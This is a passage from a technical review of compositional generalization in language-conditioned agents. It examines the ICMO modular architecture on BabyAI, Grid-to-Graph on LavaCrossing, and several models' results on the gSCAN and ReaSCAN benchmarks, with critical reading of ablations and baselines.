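3. The rule's network computes a change from the two vectors, and the entity adds it to its own: V_p ← V_p + f_r(V_p, V_c)

The W and U terms are learned matrices that all entities share. The γ terms are Gumbel noise, drawn afresh for each option.

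Suppose there are two rules and three entities: a red ball, a blue box and a grey key (all numbers invented).

| Entity | Rule 1, score | Rule 2, score | Rule 1, with noise | Rule 2, with noise | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red ball | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | rule 1 |
| blue box | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | rule 2 |
| grey key | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | rule 2 |

Rule 1 scores slightly higher for the key, but the Gumbel noise changes the choice to rule 2. With this noise, the network chooses each rule with exactly the probability that a softmax of the scores would give it, so it chooses rule 2 for the key 45% of the time and rule 1 for the ball 82% of the time. It uses only one rule at a time, whereas ordinary attention would blend the two rules for the ball in proportions of 82 to 18.

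The model then selects a partner for each entity in the same way. If the ball's noisy totals are 1.7 for the box and 0.9 for the key, the model selects the box, and the network of rule 1 receives the vectors of the ball and the box. If the ball's vector is (1.0, 0.2) and the network outputs (−0.3, 0.5), the ball's new vector is their sum, (0.7, 0.7). The key has no influence on the ball at this step.

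Picking the highest score gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the same one highest. Training therefore uses the hard choice to compute the output and replaces it with a softmax to compute the gradients.

The architecture has two versions. In the sequential version, all combinations of entity and rule compete, and only the winning entity changes. In the example, the ball with rule 1 has the highest total, 2.1, so the box and the key would not change. In the parallel version, all three entities change at once, each with its own rule and partner.

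In both versions, the model selects an entity's rule before selecting its partner, so the choice of rule cannot depend on the partner. For a locked door, the model might select an "unlock" rule and then a key of the wrong colour, and the rule's network would have to learn to change nothing in that case.

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues tested the architecture on predicting how visual scenes change. It outperformed graph neural networks, which pass messages along all the links between entities, and it handled scenes with many objects after training on scenes with few. The task did not involve instructions, though.

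### Adding language and memory

Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues put the architecture inside an agent that follows instructions and called the result ICMO, for "instruction-conditioned modular network". The entities are the 49 cells of the agent's view. At each step, the following happens:

1. Every cell picks a rule and a partner cell, and the rule's network updates the cell.
2. The updated cells go into an LSTM memory together with a single vector that represents the instruction, which a GRU has read.
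3. The memory's output determines the action and an estimate of future reward.
4. At the next step, the memory's state influences which partners the cells pick.

They used the parallel version because the whole view changes whenever the agent turns. They also report that the sparser version of the original architecture, which updates only one cell per step, performed drastically worse in BabyAI.

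The feedback in the last step works by attaching a transformed copy of the memory's state to the query with which a cell looks for a partner. Since the match is a dot product, the score splits into two terms:

score(p, j) = (V_p U^q) · k_j + (L h) · k′_j

Here h is the memory's state from the previous step, L is a learned matrix, and k_j and k′_j are the two halves of the key of cell j. The second term does not involve p, so the bonus that the memory gives each possible partner is the same whichever cell is choosing. If the goal is a blue ball, the memory could raise the bonus of cells that contain a ball. Many cells would then pick the ball as their partner and receive information about it.

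But nothing in this design keeps "blue" separate from "ball". The GRU compresses the whole instruction into one vector before the memory receives it, whereas Spilsbury and Ilin's Sparse Factored Attention matches each word with individual attributes. ICMO's rules divide up the processing of cells but not the meaning of the sentence. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a new pairing of words will work, so the case for it has to rest on experiments.

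Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues also appeal to neuroscience, comparing the memory to the prefrontal cortex, which gathers high-level information and influences the middle stages of visual processing. This comparison explains where the idea of feedback came from, but it is hardly evidence that feedback helps in a grid world.

### Results on held-out instructions

The experiments cover six BabyAI levels. All agents trained with PPO, using the same learning rate and memory size (1,024 units), for 8 to 30 million frames depending on the level. Each setting has two random seeds, and each test has 512 episodes with held-out instructions.

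The baselines are the original BabyAI agent (FiLM), the simpler convolutional one that adds the instruction only after the memory (CNN-GRU), the attention-based one (AttentionFusion) and an agent with no encoder, whose observation goes straight into the memory. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues adapted AttentionFusion from Cao and colleagues by removing the parts that handle descriptions of the environment. These are the success rates on held-out goals:

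| Level | No encoder | CNN-GRU | FiLM | AttentionFusion | ICMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionObjDoor | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| GoToSeq | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PickupLoc | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| PutNextLocal | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| OpenDoorsOrder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Synth | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

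ICMO was at least as good as every baseline on every level, and its average generalisation gap was 0.01, compared with 0.10 to 0.39 for the others. Its lead came almost entirely from ActionObjDoor, PickupLoc and Synth, because at least one baseline was within four points of it on each of the other three levels. On average, the agent without an encoder did as well as CNN-GRU and AttentionFusion, so their encoders added nothing.

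Adding each agent's generalisation gap to its average return on held-out goals gives an average return on training goals of 0.74 for CNN-GRU and 0.86 for ICMO. Their returns on held-out goals were 0.62 and 0.85. ICMO's lead of 0.23 on held-out goals therefore consists of a lead of 0.12 on training goals and a gap that is smaller by 0.11. Only the smaller gap is evidence of better generalisation, since the lead on training goals shows that ICMO learned the task better.

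Nearly all of CNN-GRU's gap comes from ActionObjDoor (0.45) and Synth (0.20). On the other four levels the gap was at most 0.03. GoToSeq and ActionObjDoor reserve the same six object descriptions for testing, yet CNN-GRU succeeded in 99% of GoToSeq episodes. A plain convolutional network with a recurrent memory can therefore handle "blue ball" as a new goal in one level and fail in another. GoToSeq instructions name several objects in a row, so each word occurs in more varied combinations, which may explain the difference. "Go to" instructions may also be more forgiving, since an agent that approaches the wrong object can often walk on to the right one. But CNN-GRU wandered little, as its successful episodes on GoToSeq took about 15% of the allowed steps, compared with 13% for ICMO.

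ICMO also learned faster. It reached 90% success on held-out goals after 3.5 million frames on GoToSeq, compared with 10.9 million for CNN-GRU, and after 4.2 million on PutNextLocal, where the best baseline needed 10.9 million. It never reached 90% on Synth. The figure for OpenDoorsOrder, 0.01 million frames, is hard to believe because, with 16 parallel environments, it amounts to 625 steps in each, far too few to learn to open doors in a given order from reward alone. An error or a quirk of the evaluation schedule seems more likely, but this does not affect the final success rates.

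### What the ablations isolate

ICMO differs from the baselines in its rules, its hard selection of partners, the point where the instruction enters and the feedback from memory. Attributing its success to modularity and sparsity would require ablations that vary the number of rules or replace the single partner with a weighted average over all cells. The reported ablations vary only where the instruction enters and what the memory feeds back into, on three of the six levels.

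| Variant | ActionObjDoor | GoToSeq | PickupLoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU, for comparison | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Rules, instruction added after the memory (IC-AC) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Rules, instruction into the memory (IC-M) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Rules, instruction mixed into the observation (IC-Input) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| IC-AC with feedback to rule selection | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
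| IC-AC with feedback to partner selection | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| IC-M with feedback to rule selection | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| IC-M with feedback to partner selection (ICMO) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

CNN-GRU and IC-AC are the closest like-for-like comparison. Both add the instruction after the memory, and they differ only in whether a convolutional network or the rules process the view. The rules raised held-out success on ActionObjDoor from 0.46 to 0.99 but lowered it on PickupLoc from 0.83 to 0.59.

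ActionObjDoor was the only one of the three levels with a large generalisation gap, and the rules closed it. CNN-GRU did well on that level's training goals, with a return of 0.88, but badly on the held-out ones. On PickupLoc, where instructions include phrases such as "in front of you", the gap was 0.03 for both networks. IC-AC did worse there because it learned the training goals less well, with a return of about 0.41 compared with 0.61 for CNN-GRU. Adding the memory feedback fixed this.

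ActionObjDoor provides the best evidence for the encoder, but its tasks don't seem to need rules about pairs. The agent has to go to one object, pick one up or open one door. Recognising a blue ball requires looking at only one cell, so the other entity in the pair is irrelevant. The improvement may therefore come from the encoder keeping a separate vector, or slot, for each cell. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues acknowledge that the slots may be key to ICMO's success. Sokar and colleagues similarly found that most of the gain from a layer of experts in Atari agents came from how the layer received its input.

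The convolutional baseline, CNN-GRU, may also have been a poor choice for this environment. *Agent, Do You See It Now?* found that when agents follow human instructions, their success on unseen tasks depends on whether the architecture of their convolutional layers suits the environment. The gap between 0.46 and 0.99 could therefore come from a poor fit between CNN-GRU and this environment rather than from a general advantage of rules.

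On PickupLoc, adding feedback to partner selection raised success from 0.74 to 0.98 when the memory contained the instruction. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues attribute this gain to the language in the memory. But the variant with feedback to rule selection and no instruction in the memory reached 0.96, even though its feedback cannot have carried the instruction. Language in the memory did help the agent finish episodes in fewer steps and learn faster. The variant without it used about 37% of the allowed steps in its successful PickupLoc episodes, compared with about 20% for ICMO, and needed 27.5 million training frames to reach 90% success, compared with ICMO's 22.7 million.

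Feedback without language even slowed learning on the easier levels. On ActionObjDoor, IC-AC reached 90% success after 0.65 million frames without this feedback and after 4.2 to 4.8 million with it.

ICMO has its largest lead on Synth (0.86 against 0.54 for the best baseline), but without an ablation there, it is unclear which of ICMO's features produced that lead.

### Why did FiLM do so badly?

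The standard BabyAI agent, FiLM, had a surprisingly low average success rate of 0.09, while the agent with no encoder reached 0.75. FiLM did learn something in training, as its average return was about 0.47 on training goals and 0.08 on held-out ones. On OpenDoorsOrder, its return was about 0.61 in training, but it succeeded in 1% of the held-out episodes, even though only the order of the doors was new.

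The models' design may explain this. FiLM rescales every cell according to the whole instruction, so an unfamiliar instruction can produce unfamiliar adjustments and give the memory inputs unlike any in training. In CNN-GRU, the input to the memory does not depend directly on the instruction, so a new one can disrupt only the last few layers.

Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues conclude that mixing language into the observation early widens the generalisation gap. Results for their IC-Input variant, which applies FiLM to the observation before the rules, partly support this. Its gap was 0.11 on ActionObjDoor and 0.12 on GoToSeq, while the variants that mix language in later had almost none. On PickupLoc, however, IC-Input had no gap and the highest success of the three variants without feedback. The agent may find location phrases easier to use when they can influence how it processes the view.

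IC-Input's results also show that early mixing alone does not explain FiLM's collapse. Over the three levels, IC-Input succeeded 85% of the time and the FiLM baseline 9%. This second comparison favours the rules over a convolutional network by a much larger margin than the one between IC-AC and CNN-GRU. It is a looser comparison, though, because the baseline uses two FiLM layers within its convolutional encoder, while IC-Input applies FiLM once at the start.

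Poor tuning of the baseline probably explains some of the rest. Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues cite the original agent as their baseline, not the improved version in *BabyAI 1.1*, and their FiLM agent barely learned the training goals on PutNextLocal.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DISC*, argue that networks that process instructions and observations with shared parameters learn shortcuts from the scene to the action and bypass the language. For robots that manipulate objects, they instead use a hypernetwork that generates all the weights of a control policy from the instruction. Their argument does not fit FiLM's results in BabyAI. An agent that ignored the instruction would do about as well on held-out goals as on training goals, but FiLM had a gap of 0.39. It seems to have depended so heavily on the instruction that it did much worse on new ones. A hypernetwork can be seen as a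 more extreme form of FiLM, since it computes every weight from the instruction instead of two numbers per channel. It would risk the same problem if an unfamiliar instruction led to unfamiliar weights.

### Two seeds and no Transformer

Each setting was run twice, and the reported spread is half the difference between the two scores, so adding it to and subtracting it from the mean gives the individual results. CNN-GRU's 0.83 ± 0.14 on PickupLoc means one run scored 0.69 and the other 0.97, which nearly matched ICMO's 0.98. On the same level, IC-AC with feedback to partner selection scored 0.64 ± 0.33, or 0.31 in one run and 0.97 in the other. When two runs differ this much, their average is a poor guide to how a third would score.

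Two runs are enough for some of the comparisons. On ActionObjDoor, CNN-GRU scored 0.36 and 0.56, while both IC-AC runs scored 0.98 or above, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The noise from testing on 512 episodes is small by comparison, with a standard error of at most about two percentage points. But the ranking of the best variants could easily change with more seeds. For example, ICMO and IC-M with feedback to rule selection both scored 0.99, and Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues chose between them based on slightly higher scores and less variance.

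None of the baselines is a Transformer. One would have been useful, because Spilsbury and Ilin's Transformer did fairly well on held-out goals when it had many demonstrations, and because ICMO is closely related to a Transformer. If ICMO had a single rule and replaced each cell's single partner with a weighted average over all cells, its encoder would be roughly one Transformer layer. Making these two changes one at a time would test modularity and sparsity separately. If the version with one rule still succeeded in 99% of ActionObjDoor episodes, the modules would be unnecessary there.

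These controls would take fairly little compute. One model needs about 99 million frames for all six levels, and ActionObjDoor accounts for 8 million of them. The full set of experiments took two months on five graphics cards, which may explain why there are only two seeds.

The paper's five metrics also do not measure how the agent uses its rules. Mittal and colleagues found that modules often collapse or fail to specialise under ordinary training, so ICMO's cells could all be picking the same rule. If they are, modularity does not explain the agent's success.

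The version published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025 describes the contribution more narrowly. According to its abstract, ICMO adds two techniques, the way language enters and the feedback from memory, to "an existing modular and sparse architecture", and the ablations confirm their value. The ablations do test these techniques. The claim that modularity and sparsity cause the improvement goes further and rests on the swap from CNN-GRU to IC-AC on one level and the looser comparison with FiLM.

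### Relations that the designer fixes by hand

ICMO has to learn which cells matter to each other. *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) instead defines the relations between cells in advance, each as a logical condition on the coordinates of two cells. For example, cell a is "right" of cell b if x_a > x_b, and "right-adjacent" to it if x_a = x_b + 1 and y_a = y_b. There are 14 relations: eight for the neighbouring cells in each direction, four for being anywhere to the right, left, top or bottom, one for sharing a row or column, and one for being adjacent in any direction.

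A relational graph convolutional network then updates each cell with a separate weight matrix W_r for every relation r:

x_a ← σ( W₀ x_a + Σ_r (1/|N_r(a)|) Σ_{b ∈ N_r(a)} W_r x_b )

N_r(a) is the set of cells that have relation r to cell a, and σ is a nonlinear function. Each relation contributes the average of its cells, transformed by its matrix. For example, if a is in the fourth column of a 10 by 10 grid and b is directly to its left, b influences a through four matrices, for "right-adjacent", "right", "adjacent" and "aligned". A cell two columns further left influences a only through "right" and "aligned". The contribution through "right" is an average over 30 cells, so a single distant object has a weak effect on that average.

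With only the eight neighbour relations, this is the same computation as a convolution with 3 by 3 filters, apart from the averaging. A convolutional network with such filters needs N layers to carry information across N cells, but the long-range relations carry it in one layer.

The full set of relations covers every pair of different cells, because any two such cells differ in row or column and so satisfy at least one of the long-range conditions. This means the interactions between entities are not sparse. The network's bias comes from sharing weights, so what it learns about lava on the left applies wherever the agent stands. ICMO, by contrast, has few interactions, and none of them has a fixed meaning.

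### Grid-to-Graph on unseen levels

LavaCrossing is a MiniGrid task in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into rivers of lava, and the difficulty level is the number of rivers. Jiang and colleagues gave the agents a view of the whole map and let them move in four directions without turning. The agents trained on level 2 and were tested on levels 1 and 3, with five training runs and 200 test episodes per model. The comparison includes Neural Logic Machines, a network that combines learning with logical rules. It received the same 14 relations, but as input data that did not determine its wiring. All three networks had between 139,000 and 149,000 parameters. The numbers are average returns:

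| Network | Two rivers (training) | One river | Three rivers | Portals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.040 |
| Neural Logic Machine | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.918 | 0.158 |
| Grid-to-Graph | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.942 | 0.096 |

With three rivers, the CNN lost 17.5% of its return, while Grid-to-Graph lost 1.7%. The Neural Logic Machine achieved most of the same gain (0.128 out of 0.152), so giving the network the relations mattered more than using them to determine its wiring.

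Besides its relations, Grid-to-Graph also differs from the CNN in how it combines features across cells. It takes the maximum of each feature over all cells, while the CNN flattens its output and passes it to dense layers, which have separate weights for every position. Jiang and colleagues ran ablations on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. With only the neighbour relations, their network beat the CNN on two games, lost on one and tied on two. Adding the long-range and alignment relations improved performance on three of the five games and harmed it on none. These ablations measure performance on the games that the agents trained on, so they do not show what caused the result with three rivers.

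For the last column of the table, Jiang and colleagues removed the gaps in the river, so that a pair of teleportation portals was the only way across. They then rewired the relations by hand, without retraining, so that cells that would normally link to one portal linked to the other. This should make the network treat the two banks as neighbours. Grid-to-Graph's return was 0.096, compared with 0.040 for the CNN, which crossed only by entering the portal by chance. If a successful crossing earned about as much as in the other levels, Grid-to-Graph succeeded about 10% of the time and the Neural Logic Machine about 16%. The paper describes this as successful zero-shot generalisation, which is generous given how rarely either model crossed.

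Grid-to-Graph did better on Read to Fight Monsters, a game in which a text explains which weapons beat which monsters and which team to fight, and the explanation changes every episode. Jiang and colleagues replaced the text with a table of relations, which they added to the relations between grid cells. To pick a weapon, the agent has to work from the target team to its monster, then to the monster's element, then to the type of weapon that beats that element. After training on 6 by 6 grids, Grid-to-Graph won 86.3% of games there and 96.6% on 10 by 10 grids, while the Neural Logic Machine won 21.0% and 19.6%. When the relations directly specified which weapon beats which monster, both networks won 93.0% on the small grids and at least 98% on the large ones. Larger grids are easier because the agent has more room to evade monsters, so Grid-to-Graph's higher win rate there does not show that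 it mastered a harder task.

Both experiments on unseen levels change the size of the problem, not the combination of words in the goal. LavaCrossing has no instructions, so its results concern what Hupkes and colleagues call productivity. For "pick up the blue ball", the fixed relations would give the network the ball's position relative to everything else, but the designer would still have to decide how to pass "blue" and "ball" to the cells. Jiang and colleagues made that decision by hand in Read to Fight Monsters, linking each weapon and monster to its entry in the table. A model that had to read the text itself, as in the game's original design, won 55% of its games on both grid sizes.

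## What do results on the gSCAN benchmark show?

The BabyAI experiments each test one or two kinds of new combination. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces gSCAN ("grounded SCAN"), which tests eight kinds, seven of them with the same training set. It extends SCAN, an earlier benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "walk left" into action symbols but has no surroundings to act in.

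### One withheld combination per test

In gSCAN, an agent stands in a grid, usually 6 by 6, among objects that each have one of four colours, three shapes (circle, square or cylinder) and four sizes. The network receives these attributes as separate numbers. An instruction tells the agent to walk to, push or pull an object, and may add an adverb that changes how the agent moves. To move "cautiously", for example, the agent looks both ways before each step.

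Suppose the agent faces east, and the small red square is one cell east and one cell south. The correct response to "walk to the small red square cautiously" has 11 actions: four turns to look both ways, a step, a right turn, four more turns and another step. The standard score, exact match, counts a response as correct only if all its actions match the recorded sequence.

The network is trained by supervised learning to predict action sequences from about 368,000 demonstrations. It normally sees the whole grid once, at the start, and then outputs all the actions. Results on gSCAN therefore show how well networks connect words to objects and recombine what they know, but they are not evidence about learning from reward. Ruis and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, expecting that it might help with long sequences but probably not with finding the target.

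The table lists the test splits with the percentage of exact matches for the two original methods.

| Split | Missing from training | Present in training | Baseline | GECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: random | nothing | the same instructions in other grids | 97.7 | 87.6 |
| B: yellow squares | "yellow square" as a description | yellow squares as targets, called "the square" | 55.0 | 34.9 |
| C: red squares | red squares as targets | red squares in the background | 23.5 | 78.8 |
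| D: novel direction | targets to the south-west | targets in all other directions | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| E: relativity | size-2 circles called "small" | the same circles called "big" or just "circle" | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| F: class inference | pushing squares of size 3 | pulling them, and pushing other heavy objects | 92.5 | 86.0 |
| G: new adverb | all but one example of "cautiously" | one example | 0.0 | 0.0 |
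| H: adverb to verb | "pull" with "while spinning" | each of them with other words | 22.7 | 11.8 |
| I: length | sequences of more than 15 actions | shorter sequences | 2.1 | not run |

The baseline has an LSTM that reads the command, a CNN that reads the grid and a second LSTM that writes the actions. GECA trains the same network with extra examples, made by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. For instance, "walk to a red circle" can become "walk to a red square" with a matching grid. Split C requires this kind of recombination, but GECA helped little on the other splits.

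The baseline's 35% on relativity is probably guesswork. When the instruction gives a size and a colour, the grid contains two circles of that colour, and the baseline was right 53% of the time, which is close to chance. On split D, it attended to the correct cell but usually walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. It ended in the correct row or column 63% of the time but never produced a correct sequence.

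### Separate modules, separate training data

Early work on gSCAN divided the task into parts. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020), in *Think before you act*, separated finding the target from producing the actions, which raised accuracy on split C to 81%. Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding*, built a network from specialised modules arranged according to the command. Its accuracy reached 95% on yellow squares and 77% on relativity, but stayed at 21% on split H.

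Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, divided the network by function instead:

1. The perception module reads the command and the grid, and outputs the agent's position and direction and the target's position.
2. The navigation module turns these into a route.
3. The interaction module works out how often to push or pull.
4. The transformation module rewrites the whole sequence to fit the adverb, for instance by inserting a full spin before each move.

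Each module trains separately on correct inputs and outputs. At test time the modules run in order, and each one receives the previous module's prediction.

Ruis and Lake also wrote a small set of rewriting rules that generates new adverbs, such as one that makes the agent take a detour, and added 150 of them to the training data. In the modular network, only the transformation module trains on these. They tested modules and extra adverbs separately and together, which is the four-way comparison that Madan and colleagues' transfer table lacked. The numbers are percentages of exact matches, averaged over five runs:

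| Split | Neither | Modules | Extra adverbs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: yellow squares | 30 | 60 | 23 | 60 |
| C: red squares | 30 | 32 | 10 | 32 |
| D: novel direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: relativity | 37 | 49 | 31 | 49 |
| G: "cautiously", five examples | 1 | 11 | 76 | 80 |
| H: adverb to verb | 19 | 26 | 25 | 77 |

On split G, the extra adverbs produced nearly all of the gain. On split H, neither change did much alone, but together they raised the score by 58 points. The standard deviation was 27 points, so some runs did far worse than others.

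The extra adverbs lowered the monolithic network's scores on B, C and E. Ruis and Lake suggest that the generated data reinforced its biases, since these examples contain no references to yellow squares either. The modular network avoided this because its perception module never trained on the generated data. The modules were therefore useful mainly for controlling which part of the network learned from which data.

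Modularity did not help when the gap in training fell within a single module. The navigation module had never planned a route to the south-west, and the system still scored 0 on split D, which requires such routes. The perception module reuses the baseline's encoder, and accuracy on red squares stayed at 32%.

Another experiment casts doubt on how generally the network learns adverbs. Ruis and Lake got almost the entire improvement on split G by adding just one adverb to the original four, with a pattern of turns that mirrors "cautiously" (right, left, left, right). They suspect that the network relies on something like the nearest neighbour in the training data.

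### A small network that passes on one cell

Hein and Diepold (2022), in *A Minimal Model for Compositional Generalization on gSCAN*, looked for a very small network that could do the task and built one with just under 50,000 trainable parameters, about a sixtieth the size of earlier models. A recurrent network with random, untrained weights turns the command into 64 numbers. A learned matrix converts these into 16 weights, one for each feature of a grid cell, and the weighted sum of a cell's features is its score. Only the features and coordinates of the highest-scoring cell go on to the next stage, so the choice of action depends on one of the 36 cells.

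Choosing the cell with the highest score also handles relative words such as "small", which are a problem for a method that judges each cell alone. In an invented example, "small circle" gives a weight of 10 to circles and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 to sizes one to four. A size-2 circle then scores 13, a size-4 circle 11 and a size-1 square 4, so the size-2 circle is chosen, even if circles of that size were never called small in training.

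Because a hard choice has no useful gradient, Hein and Diepold trained the matrix with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries random variations and moves towards the better ones. The algorithm received feedback on whether the chosen cell contained the target. They trained the rest of the model with ordinary gradient descent, including a part that attends to the agent's last 20 actions and a small controller that picks the next one.

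The network scored at least 97% on splits A, C, E, F and H. With 2% of the data, about 7,400 demonstrations, it already reached 90% to 97% on A, C, E and F. The ablations, again in percentages of exact matches, show which parts mattered:

| Version | C | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| All cells, weighted by attention, instead of one cell | 79 | 72 | 66 |
| No penalty on large weights | 96 | 74 | 40 |
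| No attention to past actions | 93 | 86 | 24 |

The penalty, known as weight decay, also made the network sparser. The full model needed only 13 of its 100 hidden neurons, while versions without the penalty used nearly all of them about equally.

Passing on one cell improved the results, but much of the performance depended on the feedback about the target. Without it, accuracy on the random split fell from 99.7% to 59%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Spilsbury and Ilin's comparison has a similar problem, because they trained the sparse model with a discriminator but not the baselines.

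Scores on yellow squares varied widely between runs, even with the feedback. About half of the ten runs scored 90% to 99%, and the others 35% to 55%. The average was higher with a tenth of the data (82%) than with all of it (74%). Hein and Diepold think that only some random starting weights favour the right solution, and that more training without the phrase "yellow square" strengthens the wrong solutions.

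### What general-purpose Transformers achieve

*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) had already tested a Transformer with no parts designed for gSCAN, in which the words attend to the grid and the grid attends to the words. It scored at least 99% on splits A, B, C, E and F, ahead of every specialised design in the comparison. Without attention between words and grid, its score fell to about 32% on B and C and to 43% on E. The architecture therefore still mattered, but its bias was towards more interaction between words and grid rather than less.

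FiLM averaged 9% on held-out BabyAI goals in Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues' experiments but reached 94% on gSCAN's yellow squares. It can evidently handle some new pairings of words when it learns from demonstrations, though it reached only 60% on red squares.

The Transformer's weakness is that it needs a lot of data. Its performance on most splits dropped sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the training set, or roughly 145,000 demonstrations. That is about 20 times as many as Hein and Diepold's network needed, although the Transformer had no feedback about the target.

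Splits D, G and H stayed at 0%, 0% and 22%. On the two adverb splits, G and H, the Transformer usually found the right object, ending in the target's cell in 98% and 88% of episodes, but it failed to produce the new sequence of turns and moves.

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) confirmed this with a stricter test in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*. Their Transformer, GroCoT, matched or slightly exceeded the earlier one on all the easier splits. When they added the target's true location to the input, GroCoT still scored 0% on splits D and G and 23% on split H.

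Sikarwar and colleagues also examined how a Transformer recombines attributes, using a reduced task in which a network only has to point to an object such as "red cylinder". A single attention layer with one head was enough. Its score for each cell in effect counts the attributes that match the command, so a red cylinder gets two large contributions and a blue cylinder gets one. Ordinary training produced these links between words and attributes, whereas Spilsbury and Ilin used a penalty and separate factors to obtain similar ones. However, the input helped by representing each attribute separately, and Sikarwar and colleagues had to change the training distribution for one of the splits.

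One caveat to their scores is that they chose the best version of each model using a few examples from every compositional split, which include combinations withheld from training. Hein and Diepold saw accuracy on split H jump and fall again between training steps in some of their ablated networks, so the choice of stopping point can affect the score.

### New directions and longer sequences

In *Recursive Decoding* (2022), Setzler, Howland and Phillips attribute the failures on D and on long sequences to the standard procedure, in which the network generates the whole action sequence from the initial grid. They kept Ruis and colleagues' baseline but updated the grid after every action and fed it back in. Once the agent has walked far enough west, the target is directly to its south, a situation familiar from training.

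With the new procedure, accuracy on split I, the length test, rose from 2% to 84%. Accuracy on split D rose only to 3%, because every agent in gSCAN starts facing east and the turns needed to go south-west never occur in training. When the agents started in random directions, accuracy on split D reached 44%. Random starting directions alone gave 0.3%, as did training on all the intermediate grids without the new procedure.

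Exact match also understates this result. On simple walking tasks from split D, the agent reached the target in 86% of cases, and in more than a third of these it took a valid route that differed from the recorded one.

BabyAI agents already observe the world after each action, so this part of gSCAN's difficulty largely comes from how the benchmark poses the task. But observing each step does not solve every split, as Setzler and colleagues' method scored only 22% on split H.

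### The approaches compared

The table gives the percentage of exact matches on each split. Setzler and colleagues' results are for random starting directions. Ruis and Lake's results are for modules combined with extra adverbs, and their figure for split G is based on five examples of "cautiously" instead of one.

| Split | Kuo and colleagues | Ruis and Lake | Hein and Diepold | Setzler and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Sikarwar and colleagues |
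|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: random | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| B: yellow squares | 95 | 60 | 74 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| C: red squares | 68 | 32 | 99 | 57 | 99 | 100 |
| D: novel direction | 12 | 0 | 2 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| E: relativity | 77 | 49 | 97 | 54 | 99 | 100 |
| F: class inference | 99 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| G: new adverb | 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H: adverb to verb | 21 | 77 | 98 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
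| I: length | – | – | – | 79 | – | – |

The table's 12% for Kuo and colleagues' model on split D comes from Qiu and colleagues, while Ruis and Lake report 6%. With either figure, no model in the table does well on every split.

A Transformer trained on the full training set did not need modules to generalise to new pairings of colour and shape, the case that resembles the blue ball.

Split H is the best evidence on gSCAN for a sparse bias. Four very different networks in the table scored between 21% and 23%, which suggests that they all solved the same easy examples. Hein and Diepold's network scored 98%. Based on their ablations, the most likely causes of the difference are attention to recent actions and weight decay. Without attention to recent actions, their network scored 24%. Knowledge of the target cannot explain the difference, because GroCoT had the true location and still failed.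 Step-by-step observation cannot explain it either, because Setzler and colleagues' network also had it.

### Harder successors and the position in 2026

*ReaSCAN* (2021) introduced a harder benchmark of the same name, on the grounds that gSCAN's restricted design does not require a network to interpret commands compositionally. ReaSCAN's commands contain relative clauses, so the agent may, for example, have to pull the blue circle that shares a row with a small green square. On the benchmark's seven compositional splits, the original LSTM baseline averages 40%, a graph network 61%, Qiu and colleagues' Transformer 70% and GroCoT 82%.

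When GroCoT is given the target's location, it solves 99.9% of every ReaSCAN split, so the difficulty lies in finding the target. Much of GroCoT's gain came from processing the words and the grid in separate attention layers before combining them. Replacing the convolutional encoder with a separate vector for each cell added less than one percentage point by itself, which is evidence against the idea that slots alone explain ICMO's success in BabyAI.

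GroCoT's lowest ReaSCAN score, 27%, reflects a flaw in the test. Commands in this split have a second "that is", as in a red square "that is" in the row of a blue cylinder "that is" in the column of a green circle. In training, "and" always introduces the second clause, and both clauses describe the square. The model treated the second "that is" as "and", which was consistent with its training data because no example showed that the clause should describe the cylinder instead. After Sikarwar and colleagues added such commands to the training set, the model scored 86% on commands with one more level of nesting.

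*NeSyCoCo* (2024), a later model with built-in structure, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. It did better than earlier non-symbolic methods on ReaSCAN's splits with new pairs of objects or relations and new clause structures. It was merely competitive on new combinations of attributes, where Transformers were already strong.

More recent work seems to be moving away from gSCAN. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) studies learning from reward, but tests it on SCAN and three benchmarks for translating sentences into formal representations.

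Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) argue in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that gSCAN and ReaSCAN mainly test whether a model can find the target, because once it has, the route usually follows directly from the grid. This argument fits ReaSCAN, but not gSCAN's splits D, G and H, where GroCoT failed even when given the target.

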